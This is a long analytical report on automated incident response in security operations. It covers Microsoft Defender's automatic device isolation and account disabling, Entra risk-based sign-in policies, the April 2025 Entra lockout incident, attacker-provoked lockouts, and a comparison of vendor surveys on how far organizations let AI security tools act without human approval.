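Analysts also need to know when the software has acted. Defender marks the incident with a tag and a yellow banner, but these don't always prevent confusion. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes a case from spring 2025 in which an employee entered a password on a phishing site. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account and restricted logins on several computers. The analysts mistook the restrictions for a spreading attack and called in the organization's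 security leaders.

The description comes from a SANS Institute paper by Marcio Enriquez, who also showed that attackers could cause Defender to disable accounts. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but told CSO Online that customers should leave attack disruption on and exclude particular users, devices or addresses if they need to.

### The 128 seconds at QNET

In the QNET attack described earlier, an employee opened a malicious file, which used mshta.exe, a program that comes with Windows, to download more code. Attackers prefer such programs because security software is less likely to block them.

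According to Microsoft's timeline, Defender took 128 seconds to isolate the computer: 102 to combine the alerts, assess the attack and choose isolation, 14 to start the action, and 12 to complete it. Defender chose isolation because the malicious code was already running and the attack seemed to involve only one computer.

If Defender had needed an analyst's approval and received it after five minutes, the process would have taken about seven minutes. Microsoft says such a delay could have given the attacker time to steal passwords and set up lasting access. Microsoft may be right, but nobody can know what this attacker would have done. Microsoft saw no attempt to reach other computers before the isolation.

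The 128 seconds are also counted from the first alert, which may have come nearly an hour after the attack began. The timeline in Microsoft's post places the opening of the file between 8:30 and 9:22 a.m., and Defender raised the alarm at 9:23. Another part of the post puts the opening at about 9:23. If the timeline is right, faster detection would have helped QNET more than faster isolation.

The choice of starting point also makes other response times hard to compare. Microsoft says Defender stops ransomware attacks in an average of 30 seconds, but doesn't say when it starts counting. In an earlier Microsoft example that trackr.live cites, Defender blocked attackers using the Akira ransomware about 30 minutes into their attack. Both figures could be accurate if the 30 seconds are counted from detection.

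QNET has a small security team and relies on Defender for the first five minutes of a serious incident. Its parent group's chief information officer said the isolation let the team concentrate on finding the cause. Without automatic isolation, a compromised computer at a company like that might stay connected until somebody is free to look at it. But this is one success that Microsoft selected, so it can't be used to estimate how often Defender isolates the wrong computer.

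### What 99% confidence means

Microsoft uses "confidence" to mean precision, the share of detections that turn out to be real attacks. At 99% precision, one detection in 100 is a mistake.

This figure is Defender's precision, the share of the incidents it contains that are real attacks. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless activity that it mistakes for an attack. Suppose Defender examines 100,000 harmless incidents and 200 real attacks, and contains one harmless incident and 99 of the attacks. Its precision is 99% and its false-positive rate is 0.001%, but neither number counts the 101 attacks it missed.

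Precision also varies with how often an organization is attacked. Imagine two companies that each suffer one mistaken containment in ten years. Over that time, Defender correctly contains 100 attacks at the first company and one at the second. Precision is 99% at the first and 50% at the second. Microsoft's figure comes from production data across its customers, so a company that rarely faces a serious attack can expect a larger share of its containments to be wrong than that figure implies.

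trackr.live found no published false-positive rate for attack disruption. The closest thing to a denominator is Microsoft's statement in November 2026 that Defender disrupts about 68,000 attacks a month. If this number includes the mistaken disruptions, 99% precision would mean up to 680 mistakes a month, or about 22 a day. That is a small number for a product as widely used as Defender, but each mistake could affect several computers. Microsoft would also have to say how many organizations the figure covers before a customer could estimate its own risk.

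Other published figures are less useful. Cyber Security News reports that Defender for Endpoint disrupts about 35,000 incidents a month, which may be an older number or a different kind of count. It also repeats a claim that successful encryption attacks on Defender customers have become 300% less likely, which is impossible because a likelihood can't fall by more than 100%.

Microsoft also uses its own models and experts to decide which detections were correct, and no independent measurement seems to be public. The tests by jeffreyappel.nl and Enriquez show that attack disruption acts when someone stages an attack. To measure its mistakes, a researcher would have to watch it for months on ordinary networks, where administrators and penetration testers do things that look hostile.

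If the 99% figure is roughly accurate, Microsoft's threshold is much more cautious than the one from the earlier formula, which was about 1% for isolating a laptop. By that formula, a 99% threshold would be right only if a wrongful isolation did 99 times as much harm as a delay. But the formula ignores mistakes that come in batches, and a faulty Microsoft detector could affect many customers at once. Many real attacks probably fall below Microsoft's threshold and wait for a person to review them.

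### Products that ask the customer to choose

Other vendors leave more of the decision to the customer. Check Point's automation product, Playblocks, can isolate a computer when Defender finds a severe infection on it. According to Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)*, the customer decides whether isolation is automatic or needs an administrator's approval. A newer version of the page lists a separate duration for each option, so customers can see and change the time limit. Microsoft doesn't publish a time limit for its own automatic isolation.

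Playblocks also has a simpler trigger, because it responds to a severe infection on one computer without needing evidence from email or accounts. It can act on attacks that wouldn't trigger Microsoft's feature, but if the customer chooses automatic isolation, it will probably isolate more computers by mistake. A company that uses both products could have two sets of rules for the same laptop.

Palo Alto Networks offers policies that keep playbooks from taking certain actions against critical assets. All are on by default, but their lists of protected assets start empty, so the policies protect nothing until the customer adds assets. By default, any user can edit the lists. Palo Alto Networks recommends restricting this to specific roles, since anyone with edit access could remove a server's protection.

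### Managed providers that isolate without asking

If an outside provider monitors an organization's systems, the contract determines whether the provider's analysts may isolate a computer without asking. Sophos's analysts, for example, normally need the customer's approval in Collaborate mode but not in Authorize mode.

In Authorize mode, the analyst can still notice, for instance, that a suspicious program belongs to a penetration test if the customer has mentioned it. Isolation will usually take longer than it did at QNET because the analyst has to read the alert first. Collaborate mode adds the time it takes to reach the customer, which could be hours at night.

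Providers also use automation, so hiring one doesn't guarantee that a person reviews each case. Red Canary's *Response Actions for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* lists full and selective isolation among the actions its automation can perform. Selective isolation keeps open the connections the customer has exempted in Defender. If a customer chooses selective isolation but hasn't exempted any connections, Red Canary's software isolates the computer fully.

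In May 2026, the month it previewed automatic isolation for workstations, Microsoft began offering its managed service for servers as a separate product. Customers can use it to have people watch the machines that Defender doesn't fully isolate on its own.

Providers don't seem to publish how many customers choose each mode. Those figures would be good evidence of what organizations delegate, because a contract commits them to more than a survey answer does. They would still be incomplete, because a contract with a provider doesn't change the settings of the customer's other software. A company could require its provider to ask before isolating any computer, while its settings still let Defender isolate the same computer automatically about two minutes after an alert.

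## Disabling accounts and revoking credentials

In the earlier example, an intruder signed in to an employee's account from abroad. Isolating the employee's laptop would not end that login, so the SOC has to act on the account. Its options range in severity from making whoever is using the account log in again to actions that can leave a company with nobody able to run its network.

### What each action interrupts

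| Action | What stops working | Who can put it right |
|---|---|---|
| End a person's sessions | Applications ask for a new login, some at once and others within about an hour | The person, by signing in again |
| Force a new password | Everything behind the login, until the person proves their identity and chooses a new password | Usually the person; otherwise an administrator |
| Disable a person's account | Every system that relies on the account | An administrator |
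| Disable a service account | Programs that log in with it, and whatever depends on them | An administrator, after somebody traces the fault to the account |
| Disable an administrator's account | The administrator's own work and any repairs only they could make | Another administrator with enough privileges |

Companies that use Microsoft 365 manage their logins in Microsoft Entra ID, a cloud service that checks who is signing in and what they may open. Microsoft explains that Entra issues two tokens after a login. The access token opens an application and lasts an hour by default. The refresh token lets the application get a new access token without asking for the password again. Ending a session means revoking the refresh token. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) warns that this may disrupt operations, but for one employee it usually means one extra login.

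An intruder can keep some access for a while after the SOC disables an account and revokes its credentials. CISA says that access tokens can't be revoked, so they work until they expire. Microsoft says that applications that support continuous access evaluation, a newer feature, can cut the user off almost immediately. Some web applications also issue their own session tokens, which Entra can't revoke. Speed therefore matters less in some applications than in others. If the intruder's access token for a mail program has 50 minutes left and the program doesn't support continuous access evaluation, skipping a five-minute review won't end access to the mail any sooner.

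A new password shuts out an intruder who has only the old one. Microsoft recommends resetting a compromised password twice if a company runs Active Directory, the Windows directory of accounts, on its own servers. An intruder may have a scrambled copy of the old password that still works as a login until all the servers have the new one.

Service accounts are harder to handle because no person is there to respond. CISA's *Reset Service Account Passwords* (2025) recommends resetting these passwords to restrict an intruder's movement, but a program can't confirm its identity on a phone or choose a new password when asked. If it doesn't receive the new password, it stops working, perhaps at night and with no obvious link to the security alert. The payment account discussed earlier is an extreme case of this problem.

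According to Microsoft, a User Administrator can disable an ordinary employee's account, but disabling an administrator's account requires the more powerful role of Privileged Authentication Administrator. CISA's *Disable On-Premise Active Directory (AD) Accounts with Privileged Roles in Entra ID* (2025) presents disabling privileged accounts as a way to stop intruders from keeping their access or gaining more. Disabling these accounts does the most to stop an intruder, but it also causes the most damage when done by mistake.

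### Why an account can be riskier to switch off than a laptop

Disabling an employee's account disrupts their work more than taking their laptop offline, because they can't work on a colleague's laptop either and probably can't email the help desk.

Microsoft says that if a company copies its Active Directory accounts to Entra, Defender's automatic "disable user" action disables the account in both. It is previewing similar actions for Okta, which manages logins to many companies' applications, and for Amazon's cloud platform. A mistake about one person could then cut them off from email, office files and cloud servers at once.

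Re-enabling an account is normally quick. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, an operator selects the account in Defender and chooses to enable it. But the operator has to sign in to Defender first, so if the software has also disabled the operators' and administrators' accounts, nobody at the company can do this.

Companies keep emergency accounts, also called break-glass accounts, that they use only when ordinary administrators can't get in. Microsoft's *Configure and enable risk policies* tells customers to exclude these accounts from automated sign-in rules. It recommends the same for service accounts, including the one that synchronizes Active Directory with Entra.

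A playbook could re-enable accounts that it disabled by mistake. *Automated Response Playbook Criteria* suggests this but warns that the playbook's service account would need carefully managed permissions. A service account that can re-enable any employee's account would be very useful to an intruder. The paper's template also has the playbook notify the help desk before it disables an account, which takes little effort and could save a locked-out employee a long phone call.

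Automation can also undo a correct action. Some companies run a script that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account. Microsoft warns that such a script could re-enable a disabled account before the attack is over.

### Sign-in policies that act on a risk score

The most common of these actions probably attract little attention because they look like ordinary login prompts. According to Microsoft's *Risk-based access policies*, Entra ID Protection, a paid part of Entra, calculates two scores. Sign-in risk is the probability that the account's owner didn't authorize a particular login. User risk is the probability that somebody has compromised the account, for example because its password has leaked. Entra compares the scores with the customer's policies during each login and applies the result without waiting for an analyst.

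A policy can block the login, require a second proof of identity or require a new password. Microsoft recommends requiring the second proof when sign-in risk is medium or high, and "risk remediation" when user risk is high. Under risk remediation, a user with a password has to provide the second proof and change the password, while a user who signs in without one has to log in again. Microsoft prefers requiring a second proof or remediation to blocking, which sometimes stops legitimate users from working.

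In the earlier example, an employee who really is at a conference abroad confirms the login on a phone, while an intruder who has only the password gets no further. A false positive now takes up perhaps half a minute instead of an evening's work, which is less time than an analyst would spend reading the alert. By the earlier formula, the software should ask for the second check no matter how weak the evidence is, much as Frick's method blocks an address that nobody uses. Microsoft still advises against acting on every low-risk login, because frequent prompts interrupt users.

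In this arrangement, the employee does the reviewer's job by passing a check on their phone, which works only if the person holding the phone is the employee. Microsoft says that passing the check clears the risk and leaves nothing for an administrator to do. An intruder who passed it would therefore also clear the warning, with the same result as if someone had wrongly closed an alert.

Legitimate users whom Entra flags as risky need an administrator's help if they haven't already registered a second way of proving their identity. Microsoft stops risky users from registering one because an intruder could otherwise register their own phone. A company can avoid most of these cases by having everyone register before it turns the policy on. Even a registered user may be blocked if the company assigns them to both a remediation policy and a blocking policy.

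### Policies that turn themselves on

Customers can write these policies themselves, but Microsoft also installs some of its own. Microsoft's policies start in report-only mode, in which Entra records what a policy would have done without enforcing it. If the customer leaves them in that mode, Microsoft turns them on. *Managed Policies* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that in August 2026 the minimum wait before this happens fell from 45 days to 30, and the advance notice from 28 days to 14. Microsoft says it may act sooner in some cases.

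In Defender's approval queue, a request that nobody answers expires without action. Here, a customer who doesn't respond delegates the decision by default. That is probably safer for a small company that would never have configured a policy, but it also means that an enabled policy isn't evidence that anyone chose it.

One of the ready-made policies requires a second check and a fresh login for high-risk sign-ins. Microsoft notes that this policy can cover service and emergency accounts, which customers may want to exclude, but an administrator who misses the notices may also miss that advice. By August, Microsoft had added a policy that makes high-risk users remediate their accounts. Another, still in preview in May, blocks AI agents' accounts that Entra rates as high-risk. Agents can't confirm a login on a phone, so the policy can't use a second check instead.

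Some outside standards also favour automatic action. According to Augmentt's *Template family*, a page for IT service providers, forcing a password change when a user's risk is rated high satisfies part of the CIS Microsoft 365 Foundations Benchmark, a widely used security checklist. Augmentt deploys its version of this policy in report-only mode and exempts the provider's technicians so that they keep access if the policy goes wrong.

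Prinos and Brush (2026), who work for the security-testing company Horizon3.ai, see a similar change in EDR products, where vendors' AI components increasingly act in place of customers' policies. In both cases, a customer who reads only its own rules will miss some of what the software can do.

### Disabling the account outright

Defender's automatic attack disruption can disable an account without review. This goes further than the "contain user" action described earlier, which blocks the account only on computers that run Defender. Microsoft lists mailbox abuse among the things that disabling an account prevents, and containment would do little to stop an intruder from reading email through a browser.

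Defender acts on Active Directory accounts through Microsoft's identity sensor on a domain controller, and on accounts that exist only in the cloud through an application that Microsoft manages. If a company hasn't installed the sensor, Defender may therefore be able to disable its cloud accounts but not the ones on its own servers.

Microsoft lists five automation levels for groups of devices, but customers can only exclude a user account or leave it included. No setting requires approval before the software disables a particular account, such as a finance director's. A company that wants this approval step has to exclude the account and write its own playbook.

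Managed security providers often have a person decide whether to disable an account. At Expel, which monitors customers' systems, analysts disable an account when evidence from several tools points to a takeover, following rules agreed with the customer. Expel calls this an "auto remediation", but it is a reviewed action because an analyst decides to trigger it. A survey respondent who uses Expel could easily describe it as automated.

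### The Entra lockouts of April 2025

On Saturday, April 19, 2025, administrators at many organizations found that Entra had flagged their users' credentials as leaked and locked the accounts. Microsoft later acknowledged that the alerts were a mistake.

The trouble had started the day before, when Microsoft discovered a logging error, according to a company advisory quoted by BleepingComputer. Microsoft had been storing short-lived refresh tokens for a small percentage of users in its internal logs, when it should have recorded only information about the tokens. It corrected the logging and invalidated the tokens as a precaution, but in doing so accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might be compromised. Microsoft said it had no indication that anyone had used the tokens without authorization.

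Invalidating the tokens should have required each user to log in only once more. The false alerts caused most of the harm because other software acted on them. An administrator quoted in TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* said the alert alone had raised users' risk from zero to high. Another received an error code for a Conditional Access policy, the type of rule that acts on risk scores. Customers' own policies, working as intended, therefore probably turned many of the alerts into lockouts.

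In Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), the writer recounts finding that Microsoft Teams wouldn't sign in. They traced the problem to 05:01 UTC, when a component called MACE Credential Revocation had forced the account to log in again. The component had appeared in the organization's system less than a minute earlier.

Many administrators blamed the new component. According to BleepingComputer, a support engineer told one of them that it was the cause, while TechRadar reports that another customer heard about a regional outage that nobody had logged. Office 365 IT Pros found nothing about the problem on Microsoft's service health page. The official advisory dates the alerts to between 4 and 9 a.m. UTC on April 20, which is probably wrong, because the writer's own logs show the lockout a day earlier.

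Microsoft's advisory gave no total for the accounts affected. The best clues come from administrators' posts on Reddit:

| Who reported it | What they saw |
|---|---|
| An IT service provider | About a third of its own accounts locked |
| A managed security provider | More than 20,000 notifications overnight, from different customers |
| An administrator quoted by TechRadar | About six accounts blocked |

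The writer at Office 365 IT Pros had only one affected account. These reports show that the problem was widespread, but they can't be used to estimate its size. The largest number is a count of notifications rather than locked accounts, and organizations with no trouble had no reason to post.

Anyone who could still sign in could easily fix a single account. The writer at Office 365 IT Pros suspected a false positive but reset the password anyway, which unblocked the account. BleepingComputer reported that Microsoft told administrators to mark flagged users as safe. The advisory gives no figure for how long users stayed locked out, and the five hours it mentions are only the period when alerts were sent. For many users, the delay probably depended on when an administrator started work. The Office 365 IT Pros writer thought the holiday weekend helped because it gave administrators time to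 make repairs, though it presumably helped less at companies whose only administrator was travelling.

Microsoft currently calls its leaked-credential detection "high fidelity" because Entra raises an alert only after confirming that a leaked password matches the user's current one. However, Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* reports that the lockouts also hit people who sign in without passwords. The false alerts evidently didn't come from a normal password match, so the accuracy of that check didn't prevent them. Microsoft promised affected customers a review of the incident, which needed to explain where these alerts came from.

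A human reviewer would have had a better chance of catching the error here than in the McAfee case. The locked accounts showed no suspicious logins, a service that tracks leaked passwords had no record of them, and some organizations received many alerts at once. Administrators spotted the pattern within hours. But holding every leaked-password alert for review would leave accounts exposed whenever the alert was right, particularly on a Saturday morning. Requiring a second check and a new password would have been a better compromise, since most users could have unlocked their own accounts.

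### When an attacker provokes the response

The 2025 lockouts were accidental, but Enriquez (2026) found in the SANS Institute paper *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* that an attacker could deliberately cause automated defences to disable an organization's accounts, including an administrator's.

Microsoft generally advises customers to keep attack disruption on and make exclusions where necessary. It told CSO Online that opting out substantially increases risk because even a few more minutes can let an intruder do serious damage to a business. It also advised customers to tune the automation by device group and said they can reverse the automated actions at any time.

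This advice is reasonable, but it only partly addresses the problem the paper raises. Tuning by device group controls what Defender does to computers, but Enriquez is concerned about accounts, for which the relevant setting is exclusion. A customer can re-enable a disabled account only if somebody can still sign in to do it. Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, told CSO Online that automatic response needs careful tuning and matters most to organizations with small security teams. Those organizations are also the least likely to have someone available to do the tuning.

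Microsoft's figure of 99% precision doesn't show how the software performs against an attacker who wants to trigger a lockout. Microsoft measures precision on production data, in which most intruders presumably try to avoid detection, while this attacker would make detection more likely. The lockout might even count as a success in the statistics, since Defender would have correctly detected an attacker.

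A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much a lockout provoked by an attacker could matter. Suppose a company expects one account takeover a year, and disabling the account immediately saves $100,000. At 99% precision, it can expect about 0.01 mistaken disablings a year, which at $30,000 each would cost about $300. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that an attacker provokes a lockout of the whole company, costing $2 million. The expected loss from that is $20,000 a year.

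| | Expected yearly effect |
|---|---|
| Faster response to real takeovers | saves $100,000 |
| Mistakes on ordinary activity | cost $300 |
| Provoked lockouts | cost $20,000 |
| Provoked lockouts if a protected emergency account cuts the damage to $200,000 | cost $2,000 |

On these assumptions, provoked lockouts cost nearly 70 times as much as ordinary mistakes, so a company that looked only at the false-positive rate would badly underestimate the risk. The feature is still worth having, and would remain so until the yearly chance of a provoked lockout reached about 5%. Nobody can estimate that chance well from past incidents, because attackers may start using the technique once they learn it works. But an attacker who can provoke a lockout could probably do other harm anyway, so only the additional damage should count against the automation.

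The last row supports Microsoft's preference for selective exclusions over opting out. Excluding an emergency account gives an attacker a target that Defender won't disable, but a company should almost never use such an account, so it can have a person check every login immediately. Checking every login would be impractical for an administrator who logs in 20 times a day.

Enriquez also calls for system-wide limits and for safeguards that depend on an account's privileges. For example, software could refuse to disable the last working administrator account, or cap the number of accounts it disables until somebody confirms that the attack is real. Like the cap on isolations discussed earlier, a cap on disabled accounts would slow the response to a real attack. A company with staff on duty overnight could accept that delay more easily than one without.

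## What organizations say they allow

Most of the evidence on how many organizations let security software act without review comes from surveys. Product documentation shows only what the software can do. The best-known figures seem to disagree, putting the share of organizations that let software respond to threats by itself at 14%, 26% or 32%, depending on the survey.

### Six recent surveys

Those figures come from surveys by three security vendors. Darktrace, which sells AI security products, asked how much autonomy AI has in respondents' SOCs. Tines asked what security teams use AI for. Kai surveyed chief information security officers (CISOs), mainly about fixing software vulnerabilities. Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* and SecurityInfoWatch's *AI-driven threats push CISOs toward machine-led security, Kai finds* both report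 Kai's results.

SANS ran two broader surveys. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) covers how SOCs work, and *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covers AI in security generally. The sixth survey is about running IT systems rather than defending them. Riverbed, which sells software for monitoring networks and applications, sponsored it, and *Australian firms see AI IT gains but still demand oversight* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives the main results.

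| Sponsor and source | Date | Who answered | Question, in quotation marks where exact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darktrace | October–November 2025 | 1,540 security leaders and staff in 14 countries | "Level of AI autonomy in your SOC today" | 14%: AI can act independently, including some remediation. 70%: AI can act with human approval. 13%: AI only recommends. |
| Tines, in Cybersecurity Dive | Published November 2026 | 70 security leaders and practitioners | What the team uses AI for, and how far it has integrated AI | 64% use AI for detection and 26% for containment. 9% call their use heavily integrated, with autonomy on some decisions. |
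| Kai, in Campus Technology | June 2026 | 500 CISOs at companies with revenue of at least $500 million | Which automated actions the organization allows | 55% allow asset discovery, 49% vulnerability prioritization, and 32% remediation without human approval. |
| Horizon3.ai, for SANS, in Crowley | Published June 2026 | 444 people in security operations | "Is AI/ML a defined part of your SOC operations?" | 36% say yes. 43% say no, but they use it. |
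| 14 vendors, for SANS, in Bromiley | Published July 2026 | 536 IT and security professionals | Whether AI falls short in detection and response; whether a policy covers generative AI | 63% report significant shortcomings. 41% have a strict policy, and 39% use AI informally with no policy. |
| Riverbed, in Lagonsin | Published October 2026 | 1,200 business leaders, IT leaders and technical specialists in seven countries | Whether the organization hesitates to let AI make operational decisions without human approval | 77% hesitate. |

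### Why 14%, 26% and 32% can all be true

Suppose a manufacturer's SOC uses an AI agent to investigate alerts and prepare to isolate laptops, but an analyst approves each isolation. The IT department also has a script, with no AI, that installs browser updates overnight without human approval.

This company belongs with the 70% in Darktrace's survey whose AI acts only with approval. It is also among the 26% in Tines' survey that use AI for containment, and it could be among the 32% in Kai's survey that allow automated remediation. It can give all three answers honestly even though no laptop has gone offline without review.

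Darktrace asked only about AI. A SOC could truthfully answer that its AI only makes recommendations, even if it uses a playbook without AI to isolate any laptop running a credential-stealing tool. The 14% figure may therefore be far too low for automation of all kinds. It may also be too high for AI that isolates computers or disables accounts, because "some remediation actions" could mean only removing phishing emails.

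Tines' figure counts any use of AI for containment, whether or not a person reviews it. Tines gives isolating a host and disabling an account as examples, which are more specific than "remediation", but a team can use AI for either and still approve every action. The Tines result most comparable to Darktrace's 14% is the 9% whose AI has autonomy on some decisions.

Darktrace's respondents also reported using AI much more often than letting it act independently. Darktrace found that 67% had agentic AI, which can carry out multi-step tasks, among their security tools. In Darktrace's *Cybersecurity Tools*, 48% named automated response and containment as an area where AI is having the greatest impact. Some may have been describing the industry rather than their own SOC, but much of the automated response that people credit to AI presumably still needs human approval.

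Kai's 32% concerns a different job, vulnerability management, where remediation usually means fixing a weakness before an attacker exploits it, often by installing a patch. The IT team can test the patch on a few computers first and choose a quiet hour for the rest, but a SOC that suspects an intruder is on a laptop doesn't have that freedom. Campus Technology reports that 60% of organizations take more than seven days to fix a critical vulnerability, so a few minutes of review would make little difference to most of them.

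The two accounts of Kai's survey also differ in wording. SecurityInfoWatch writes that 32% permit automated remediation and doesn't mention approval. It adds that more than 60% said automated actions and checks on completed fixes still require human intervention. The second figure fits Campus Technology's stricter wording, since the two groups together would make up nearly the whole sample.

### How far chance could explain the difference

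Tines' 26% represents about 18 people. If the 70 respondents were a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 / 70) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percentage points either way, which gives a range of roughly 16% to 36%. The range includes Kai's 32%, so chance alone could account for the difference between those two results. It probably can't account for the gap between Tines and Darktrace, whose margin is less than 2 points.

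The 9% with some autonomy is only about six people. A method suited to small counts gives a range of roughly 4% to 17%, which includes Darktrace's 14%, so the two surveys don't clearly disagree on their most similar questions.

These ranges assume random sampling, which Tines doesn't claim to have used. It states in Cybersecurity Dive that the findings describe its respondents, not the industry. People who already like automation may be more willing to answer an automation company's questions, and the margin of error doesn't account for that.

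Neither Darktrace's survey nor Kai's covers small companies. Darktrace surveyed people online, all at organizations with at least 500 employees, and Kai's companies were larger still. A small company with two IT staff and nobody on duty at night perhaps has the best reason to let software isolate a computer without review.

### Counting AI use

The percentages in the SANS surveys are much higher because most of the questions are about using AI. Crowley reports that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, 36% with a defined workflow and 43% without one. The only other answers were that the SOC prohibits the tools or that the respondent didn't know. The 79% may be slightly too high because anyone whose SOC permitted AI but didn't use it had no accurate answer to choose.

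Neither the 79% nor the 36% measures unreviewed action. An analyst who asks a chatbot to explain a log entry counts toward the 79%, and the defined workflows behind the 36% can require approval at every step. Crowley is more worried about the 43%, who use AI without much structure or validation. Their SOCs are very unlikely to have authorized in advance what the AI does. Much the same applies to the 39% in the AI survey who use generative AI with no policy.

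One question in Bromiley's survey comes close to measuring unreviewed action. Among the 78% of respondents who actively use AI, 7% chose "fully autonomous" when asked how mature their use was. The questionnaire described this as AI operating with very little oversight. That is about 5% of all respondents. The 7% is probably an undercount, because respondents could pick only one answer and the others included "mature production" and "mission-critical", so a SOC whose AI was both mission-critical and autonomous had to choose between them.

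Dynatrace's *Pulse of Agentic AI 2026* (2026), which covers IT and business uses of AI agents, reports that 13% of organizations have fully autonomous agents. Questions about AI that already acts with little or no supervision have thus produced figures of 7%, 9%, 13% and 14%. Some of this agreement could be chance because the questions differ, but the four figures together are better evidence than any one alone.

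Dynatrace also reports that people verify 69% of the decisions agents make. This is a share of decisions, not of organizations, and "verify" could mean checking a decision before or after it takes effect.

The SANS results on reliability help explain the caution. In Bromiley's survey, 63% of respondents reported significant shortcomings, about two-thirds said AI guidance had pointed their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had more than 20 times. These were presumably mostly bad recommendations that a person could still reject, but the survey doesn't separate them from cases where software acted on its own mistake.

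### What respondents count as AI, and as allowing it

Many of the antivirus programs and mail filters that act without review use machine learning. If respondents had counted them, far more than 14% would have told Darktrace that AI acts independently, so they evidently had newer products in mind. Survey answers could also miss Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, because a security manager could answer "with human approval" while Defender contains computers without that approval.

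Darktrace suspects that some respondents misidentify the kinds of AI they use. Executives and managers reported above-average use of every kind, which Darktrace thinks may be because they are more susceptible to vendors' hype. The 67% who said they had agentic AI may therefore include some whose products were only marketed as agentic.

"Allow" is also ambiguous. In Kai's survey, 55% of CISOs said they allow automated asset discovery, which means having software list the organization's computers and programs. It is hard to believe that the other 45% of these large companies forbid it, since discovery normally changes nothing and a company with 20,000 computers can't count them by hand. Many CISOs probably reported what they had installed rather than what they would permit, and they may have answered the question about remediation the same way.

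Darktrace reports that 74% of respondents are limiting AI's autonomy in their SOC until explainability improves, meaning until people can better understand why the software reached a decision. But 89% said they already had good visibility into the reasoning behind AI's outputs, so at least 63% must have said both. They may understand the explanations and still want better ones, or they may have simply agreed with the statements the survey offered. If the survey had asked an open question, some of the 74% might have given a different reason for limiting AI, such as fear of shutting down the wrong server.

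### The same opinion under different headlines

The wording of the Riverbed result changed as it spread. Lagonsin reports that 77% of organizations were *hesitant* to let AI make operational decisions without human approval. Kobie (2026), in *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations*, writes that these organizations *didn't want* to allow it. The headline of The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026) states that 77% *require* human approval. An organization can hesitate and later turn the feature on, so only Lagonsin's wording is safe to use.

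Another Riverbed figure changed in a similar way. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* that companies have automated 19% of their IT operations. Kobie reports this as one in five organizations running automated IT operations. If every company had automated a fifth of its work, Pogorelec's statement would be true, but Kobie's would be badly misleading.

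Desmond (2026), in *80% of network pros are OK with giving AI an autonomous role*, reports on a survey by Cisco and the research firm Omdia in which 80% of respondents were comfortable giving AI a "high or fully autonomous role" in running networks. That figure depends heavily on what the sponsor counted as autonomous. It includes the 56% of all respondents who would give AI this role only if a human approved the actions, as well as the 24% who were comfortable with no human oversight.

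Riverbed's 77% leaves 23% who didn't say they hesitated, almost the same as Cisco's 24%. The surveys asked different populations different questions, so the match may be a coincidence, but both suggest that roughly a quarter of IT professionals are relaxed about AI acting without approval. Riverbed presented this as reluctance, while Cisco's *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026) says that "the autonomy consensus already happened".

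Even for ranking vulnerabilities, which changes nothing on any system, the result depends on whether the question is about trust, confidence or permission. In Seemplicity's *88% of Enterprises Use AI for Security, but Only 31% Trust It* (2026), 31% fully trusted AI's recommendations to influence the ranking. In Bromiley's survey, 40% were confident in AI's ranking decisions without human involvement, and in Kai's, 49% allowed software to do the ranking. The samples differ, and Kai's question covered automation generally, but it makes sense that more organizations would allow a task than fully trust the software that does it. Arctic Wolf's question about blocking addresses, discussed earlier, was also about trust.

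Strike48's *2026 State of Agentic Security* (2026) surveyed 100 CISOs, deputy CISOs and security directors. Of these, 84% agreed that AI agents should do first-level SOC work, but only 22% were ready to automate even its basic tasks.

### What the sponsors sell

The sponsors' interests probably affect which questions they ask and which answers they promote more than they affect the counts. A vendor can use a high number to persuade customers that their competitors have already adopted automation, or a low one to persuade them that they have a problem it can solve.

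Darktrace sells AI that isolates and stops attacks, and it presents distrust as a problem of explainability, which a vendor can offer to improve. Tines argues that teams haven't agreed on when AI may act. That seems true, but teams also need software to carry out the rules they agree on. In Tines' *Voice of Security* (2026), a separate survey of more than 1,800 people, 92% said an "intelligent workflow platform", the kind of product Tines sells, would be very or extremely valuable.

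Kai had just released a product called Auto Remediation when it published its survey. According to SecurityInfoWatch, the product determines which vulnerabilities software can fix alone and prepares the rest for technical staff. The survey found that 52% of CISOs considered lack of trust in automated decisions the biggest obstacle to more automation, a concern the product clearly addresses by sending doubtful cases to people. Riverbed reported that 92% of respondents expected the monitoring and governance of AI to become a critical part of IT.

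SANS is more independent because it sells training rather than security software, but it lists 14 sponsors for the AI survey, including Microsoft, Google and Arctic Wolf. Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI for investigating alerts. SANS also has a reason to find that staff need more training. The finding that 63% see significant shortcomings in AI is easier to believe because it is awkward for nearly all of these companies.

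### Executives report more autonomy than analysts

Darktrace broke its results down by job:

| Respondents | AI can act independently | AI can act with approval | AI only recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISOs | 18% | 75% | 5% |
| IT managers | 15% | 71% | 12% |
| Security architects | 9% | 61% | 25% |
| Threat analysts | 9% | 58% | 27% |
| Whole sample | 14% | 70% | 13% |

Darktrace compares the 18% for executives with the figures for other roles and suggests that leaders believe they have deployed the newest technology, while practitioners are more realistic. Comparing executives with the whole sample understates the gap, because the sample includes them. CISOs reported AI that acts independently twice as often as architects or analysts did.

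Darktrace's 14% therefore depends on who took part. Darktrace says most participants held leadership roles, though its shares for the roles add up to 112%, so some people probably chose more than one. If it had surveyed only architects and analysts, it would have reported 9%. All of Kai's respondents were CISOs, so its 32% may also be high.

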